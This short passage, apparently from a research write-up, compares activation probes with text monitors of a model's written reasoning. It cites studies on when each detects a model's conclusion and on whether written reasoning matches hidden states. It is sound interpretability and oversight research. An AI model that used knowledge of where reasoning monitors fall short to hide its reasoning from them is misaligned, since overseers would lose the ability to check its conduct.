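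The closest results are indirect. In experiments by Boppana's group, the probe and the text monitor converged by the end of the reasoning on easy problems, but by then the text usually states the answer, so both can detect it there. Li and colleagues compared the answer with the written reasoning, not with hidden states. Ye and colleagues used probes to decode the correct conclusion about equally well in models whose answers responded to the text in opposite ways.
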